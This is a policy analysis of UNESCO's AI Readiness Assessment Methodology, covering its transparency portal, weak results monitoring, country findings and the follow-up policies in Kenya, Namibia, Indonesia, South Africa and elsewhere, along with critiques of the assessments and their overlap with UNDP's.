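The Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory should be where readers can find out which reports exist. In 2023 UNESCO called it an "online transparency portal" and expected to unveil it within weeks. It launched in February 2024, at UNESCO's global forum in Slovenia. UNESCO developed it with ITU and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the McGovern Foundation supported it, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie galvanises support for a global AI Ethics Observatory*. Chile, Senegal, Brazil and Morocco were the first countries to share readiness information there.

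The Observatory offers country results, research and examples of good practice. The Government of Slovenia's *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant* (2024) describes it as a knowledge hub that would collect the readiness assessments. According to ITU's entry, it will include the results "from all countries participating in the RAM exercise". With all of these results, officials in a country about to start could read how a neighbour answered the same questions, and researchers could check UNESCO's totals against a list.

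Some completed reports have not been published promptly. Egypt's communications ministry launched the country's report in September 2025, but the report was "not yet public", according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report* (2025). A launch is therefore poor evidence that a report is available. The African centre also had two completed assessments that outsiders could not read. Governments may want time to review the text or pick a good moment to release it, and a short delay does no harm. But civil society groups cannot hold the ministry to a report's recommendations until it is published.

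Some reports are also available elsewhere, which makes a complete count harder. Bangladesh's, *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), has been on UNDP's website since 23 November 2025.

### How UNESCO measures its own results

UNESCO has been fairly frank that its monitoring is generally weak. Its results framework for 2020–2023 had no outcome indicators, so it relied on output indicators. Here, an output would be a readiness assessment, and an outcome would be a law or budget that changed because of it. Under such a framework, UNESCO gets credit for the number of countries it reaches, which may be why its officials quote that number.

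The output figures have problems too. UNESCO admitted in the same results report that it had set some targets "conservatively", which led many indicators to show very high performance. It left its scorecards out of the report for this reason. It also blamed a 20-year-old monitoring system that could not systematically link results to spending. UNESCO may therefore not know what a successful readiness assessment costs. It has promised better indicators in its programme for 2026–2029.

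The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which examines UN agencies from outside, reviewed the whole of UNESCO in 2025 and reached similar conclusions. The inspectors held about 120 meetings with 149 people. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026) concluded that UNESCO's evaluations had improved but that staff did not yet systematically use the findings in planning. Field offices had high vacancy rates and weak performance monitoring, and they coordinated poorly with headquarters. These problems are especially serious for the RAM because headquarters and field offices run it together, and the field offices are closest to the ministries that must act on a report.

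Goitsemang also found that voluntary contributions had become central to keeping UNESCO running. A project with a fixed end date, such as Japan's for 2022–2024, can pay for a questionnaire, workshops and a launch. The laws and institutions that a country report recommends usually take longer. By then the grant may have run out, and nobody may be responsible for checking whether the recommendations were carried out.

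## What the later reports found and what governments did next

The country reports that followed Chile's describe similar problems in very different places: patchy internet access, too few people with technical skills, little money for research, and weak or unfinished data protection laws. Governments have made some use of the reports. Kenya included its results in its national AI strategy, and Namibia opened an AI institute that its report had recommended. But in both countries, as in Chile, the idea came before the assessment.

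### The same gaps in different countries

In its November 2025 submission, UNESCO illustrated each dimension of the questionnaire with findings from one country. For infrastructure it used Kenya, where 17% of people in rural areas had internet access, compared with 44% in urban areas, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi.

The gap is surely real, but the two percentages are doubtful. A table of the assessment's results in the national strategy, *Kenya AI Strategy* (2025), gives countrywide internet use as 40.8% in early 2024. For all three figures to be right, about 88% of Kenyans would have to live in urban areas, but most live in the countryside. The figures probably come from different years or use different definitions. Anyone using a second assessment to measure Kenya's progress will need to know which explanation is right.

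In South Africa, 15% of people had basic computer skills, compared with a world average of about 44%, and 5% had advanced skills, compared with 7.5%. UNESCO concluded that countries should give priority to advanced computing and AI training. South Africa may need to give priority to basic training instead, because it is much further behind the world average in basic skills than in advanced ones.

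Indonesia spends 0.2% of its GDP on research and development, less than Chile's 0.34% and about a tenth of the global average given in *Are we ready for AI research in Indonesia?* (Wibawa, 2025). The assessment team also estimated that Indonesia would need 9 million more technology workers by 2030. The Jakarta Post repeated that estimate in *RI struggles with regulatory infrastructure gaps in AI adoption* (2025), five months after the report came out.

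UNESCO used Senegal as its example of exclusion. Women made up fewer than 30% of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics there. UNESCO also described farming tools and environmental models trained on data from urban, French-speaking areas that failed in rural areas and local languages. It named no tool and gave no measurements, so it may have been illustrating what could go wrong rather than reporting a documented failure.

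*Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* acknowledges that the country's team had too little data to assess the economic dimension thoroughly. Cambodia has nearly universal access to electricity and a narrowing gender gap in internet use, but no representative in the bodies that set AI standards. In India, the assessment team counted about 16% of the world's AI talent and more than 86,000 AI-related patents since 2010, according to Digital Watch.

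The Dutch government already runs a central register of the algorithms it uses, which has strengthened public trust, according to the country report. European Union law also covers much of what other countries still have to legislate. The recommendations for the Netherlands were mostly about maintaining attention to AI governance, according to TNO Vector. By contrast, Namibia's recommendations included passing a data protection law.

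The governments concerned probably knew most of these facts already, including that rural schools are offline. The country reports are worth their cost only if they get ministries to agree on a list of problems and then act on it.

### From report to policy

The five questions used for Chile give these answers for four other countries:

| Measure | After the report? | Cites it? | Adopts a specific recommendation? | Officials credit it? | Already under way? |
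|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's AI strategy | Yes | Yes, at length | Yes, to write a strategy | Loosely | Yes |
| Namibia's AI institute | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably | Proposed in 2022, not built |
| Indonesia's roadmap and ethics guidelines | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | They praise the diagnosis | Policy work, yes |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly, through an earlier framework |

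Kenya offers the clearest written evidence that a government used its assessment. Its national AI strategy summarises the RAM findings under all five dimensions, including the 2019 data protection law and the shortage of women in AI. The Kenya Delegation to UNESCO reported in *Kenya hosts the Eastern Africa Sub Regional Forum for Artificial Intelligence* that UNESCO had presented the results to the Kenyan minister in 2024, that one key recommendation was to develop a national AI strategy, and that this process had started. The government's digital master plan for 2022–2032 had already pointed to the need for such a strategy.

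The RAM was one of many inputs to the strategy, which places a table from Oxford Insights' ranked index straight after the UNESCO table. The strategy also drew on interviews, focus groups, town hall meetings and an online survey with responses from 17 counties. Participants raised many of the same points as the assessment, such as the skills shortage, poor data and weak infrastructure, so it is impossible to tell whether any priority in the strategy came from the RAM. The strategy also introduces the RAM as an example of the "various indices" that have rated countries, although UNESCO designed it not to be an index.

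Namibia turned a specific recommendation into an institution. Its country report called for a national responsible AI institute, according to *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready* (van der Walt). On 23 September 2026, the National Commission on Research, Science and Technology opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute. *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (Whitehead, 2026) traced the institute's structure to gaps that Namibia's assessment had found.

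This was very probably the UNESCO assessment, which the commission had carried out with UNESCO and the education ministry. Van der Walt lists four persistent challenges from the country report: no formal AI regulation, limited expertise, gaps in infrastructure and low public awareness.

However, Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen (2026) acknowledge in *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration* that a government task force on the "fourth industrial revolution" had recommended a national AI institute in 2022. The national development plan for 2025–2031 also called for an AI research centre. So the idea did not come from the assessment, though the assessment may have influenced the institute's design and perhaps helped to advance a proposal after three years. That would be a real contribution, with better evidence behind it than UNESCO has for its influence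 on Chile's cybersecurity law.

Namibia's AI strategy has progressed more slowly. When the country report was launched in 2025, the plan was to follow it with a national strategy and an advisory council, according to Gaiseb's *Namibia assesses AI readiness*. Later accounts differ, but Peters and colleagues are best placed to know because they work at the commission developing the strategy. In early 2026 they wrote that Namibia had no national AI strategy and listed finishing it among the next steps.

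In October, Namibia's cabinet told the information ministry and the prime minister's office to write an internal policy on how civil servants use AI (Shiimi, 2026, *Govt AI policy in the works to guide civil servants*). This policy is much narrower than a national strategy, which Namibia still appears not to have finished in late 2026.

The commission's AI working group contributed to the assessment and is now helping to develop the strategy, so the findings are unlikely to be lost between the two projects. But, as in Chile, some of the people developing the strategy have little reason to question the findings, because they helped produce them.

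Indonesia and UNESCO announced the completed assessment in October 2024, and the report came out in February 2025. UNESCO (2024) said the report was meant to influence "ongoing" policy and regulation, so the government was already working on both when the findings arrived. In June 2025, Deputy Minister Nezar Patria presented the findings at UNESCO's global forum in Bangkok and said the RAM had helped Indonesia assess its AI development comprehensively, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia shares AI-RAM insights at UNESCO Global Forum* (2025). His remark did not credit the RAM with any policy.

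The committee behind the Indonesian assessment met again about a year later, while officials were drafting a national AI roadmap and ethics guidelines. The timing was good because it let people who knew the findings compare them with the drafts before the government settled the text. Whether the comparison changed anything is unclear. A list of the recommendations showing which ones the roadmap adopts would make this clear.

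South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment in March 2026. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list contained "various fictitious sources", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). It is unclear whether the draft cited the UNESCO assessment. Even if it did, a citation in that list would have been poor evidence that anyone had read the assessment.

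South Africa has another chance to use its assessment in the replacement draft. The draft is due before cabinet by March 2027, months later than the government had promised, and will open for public comment only after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). The country report will be at least two years old by then.

Middle East AI News reported that the recommendations from Egypt's assessment were to go into the country's second AI strategy. That strategy starts in 2025, the year the assessment report was launched, so it may draw on earlier drafts of the report. Outsiders could not check which recommendations the strategy had used because the report was still unpublished.

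Ghana launched its assessment, with European Commission support, before its AI strategy came out, and expected the results to inform the strategy, according to CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy*. This is a better sequence, but it works only if Ghana waits for the results before finishing the strategy.

Little has followed in Cambodia so far. Its entry in the OECD's policy database, updated in July 2026, still recorded no finalised national strategy. The government is drafting rules, but that work was already under way at the time of the assessment. Cambodia's report is recent, so this is not yet a failure, but no progress can be credited to the assessment so far.

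### Old advice and the case for a baseline

The sharpest criticism of a country report comes from Lameck Amugongo, a Namibian AI specialist based in Europe. He wrote in an opinion article for The Namibian that Namibia's report "offers little that is new" and mostly repeats the 2022 task force. He also pointed out that OpenAI did not carry out a readiness assessment before it built ChatGPT. He would rather spend the money on skills and practical projects, such as electricity and computer labs for 14 rural schools a year.

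He is right that much of the advice was old. The institute, digital skills, infrastructure and ethical governance were all on the earlier list. His complaint about "millions" is also fair if he means Namibian dollars, since an assessment costs around US$200,000, which is a few million in that currency.

His alternative is less convincing. Donors had earmarked the money for AI governance, so Namibia probably couldn't have spent it on school electricity. The assessment team reported that 1,311 of Namibia's 2,004 schools had internet access in 2023. His programme would reach 70 schools in five years, about a tenth of the 693 without access. Those 70 would benefit far more from a computer lab than from a report, but someone still has to plan for the rest. The comparison with OpenAI doesn't work either, because a company building a product doesn't need to coordinate ministries or pass a data protection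 law.

The main reply to Amugongo is that a strategy needs an agreed starting point. *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, makes this case for Namibia. Two ministries, the research commission and the prime minister's office share responsibility for Namibia's digital policy, with unclear mandates and limited coordination. If each has its own view of what is missing, they will probably duplicate work or leave gaps. A common report can prevent this even if it contains no new ideas.

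This is a decent argument, but a baseline is useful if somebody builds on it, and Namibia has only partly done so. CIPIT says that success depends on turning the report into policy, and the education minister, Sanet Steenkamp, used the foreword to urge Namibians to move "from assessment to implementation". Amugongo would agree with both, but he predicted that the report would go unused. The unfinished strategy supports that prediction, although the new institute is evidence against it. The data protection bill dates from 2023, but Namibia still had no comprehensive data protection law when Peters and colleagues wrote in early 2026.

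Amugongo also accused the report of confusing AI policy with general digital policy, such as data protection. On data protection, the report has the better case, because AI systems in hospitals and schools process a lot of personal data. CIPIT notes that without a data protection law, Namibians have no clear recourse if such a system misuses their data. But the objection does apply to some of the questionnaire, such as the questions on mobile coverage and school internet access. A country could improve both without governing AI any better.

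### Do readiness measures suit African countries?

A second criticism is that readiness measures suit African countries poorly. In *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa*, Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared seven existing frameworks and then studied Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola. The frameworks included the Oxford Insights index, Stanford University's AI Index and a tool from the technology company Cisco, but not the RAM. They submitted the paper in November 2023, before any African country report was public.

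Their complaints are mostly about how ranked indices handle missing data. Oxford Insights' 2022 index covered 52 of the African Union's 55 members, but its open data indicator came from a source with data on only 23 of them. Countries without data received a zero instead of a "not available", which could lower their rank. Another indicator relied on a university ranking that included African universities only from South Africa and Egypt.

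Scores could also overstate a country's strengths. Mauritius ranked highest among African states in the index and did well on data and infrastructure, but Diallo and colleagues found weaknesses in its data regulation. By contrast, they thought Kenya's governance score was too low given its policy efforts.

The RAM avoids the worst of this problem because it has no total score for missing data to lower. Cambodia's team could simply state that its economic data were thin. Diallo and colleagues recommended "more targeted qualitative assessments" based on laws, strategies and local context. UNESCO was starting to do assessments of this kind. They also praised the African observatory whose team later led nine of UNESCO's assessments.

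Part of the criticism still applies, however. Where the RAM's international datasets have gaps in Africa, national teams must find substitutes. A lack of evidence can also be harder to notice in prose than in a score of zero. The Kenyan summary, for example, includes the need for "a robust research and development ecosystem", which would be true of almost any country and gives a ministry nothing to measure.

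### UNDP's assessments and the risk of assessing countries twice

UNDP's AI Landscape Assessments serve much the same purpose as UNESCO's and also do not rank countries. UNDP carries them out where governments ask for them and where they fit its own programmes. In its July 2026 synthesis of the first 26 assessments, UNDP warns that they are not a representative sample.

The main difference is that UNESCO starts with an ethical standard and asks what laws, skills and institutions a country needs to meet it. UNDP starts with the AI already arriving through government purchases, suppliers' platforms and sector programmes, and asks which missing conditions have become the real constraint. For a health ministry that has already bought a diagnostic system, knowing who checks it and whether the ministry can change supplier is much more urgent than knowing how many AI patents the country has.

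UNDP's approach fits 2026 better, now that more than a billion people use AI and few governments can still prepare before it arrives. It is also closer to the practical work that Amugongo wanted. But UNESCO's assessments also cover how governments use AI. The RAM includes questions about rules for government purchases of AI, Cambodia's team described pilot projects in the public sector, and, according to Digital Watch, El Salvador's report covers AI that public services already use. UNESCO's advantage is that all its member states have adopted its standard, so campaigners can hold a government to it. If an assessment starts from the adoption of AI, assessors could more easily take the purchases for granted and consider only how to manage them.

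UNDP's synthesis describes patterns across countries rather than individual cases, so it doesn't show how many of them also had a UNESCO assessment. UNDP had completed or started 36 assessments, and UNESCO counted 80 countries. If the two agencies had chosen independently from about 140 developing countries, roughly 20 would be on both lists. The true number could be lower if the agencies coordinate, or higher if the same eager ministries apply to both.

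There is some evidence of both. In Bangladesh, UNESCO and UNDP seem to have cooperated, apparently sharing one assessment. A library entry for UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) dates the draft to April 2025 and links to the government's website. In November, UNDP published the report, which uses UNESCO's method.

South Africa has had at least two assessments. In March 2025, soon after its UNESCO report became public, a German development programme launched an AI maturity framework there. BMZ Digital.Global's *South Africa’s readiness for AI integration* calls the framework the first of its kind in the country and on the continent. The two methods differ, but both are used to find gaps in national readiness. Neither prevented the trouble with the draft policy.

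Uganda, one of five countries that expressed interest in the RAM after the forum in Kenya, may be the next to carry it out. The following year, ITU (2025) published an assessment of Uganda's AI landscape, based on work with public and private organisations. If UNESCO now starts from scratch, many of the same officials will have to answer similar questions again. Reusing ITU's data would reduce this repetition and leave more of the budget for acting on the answers, which most countries have found hardest.
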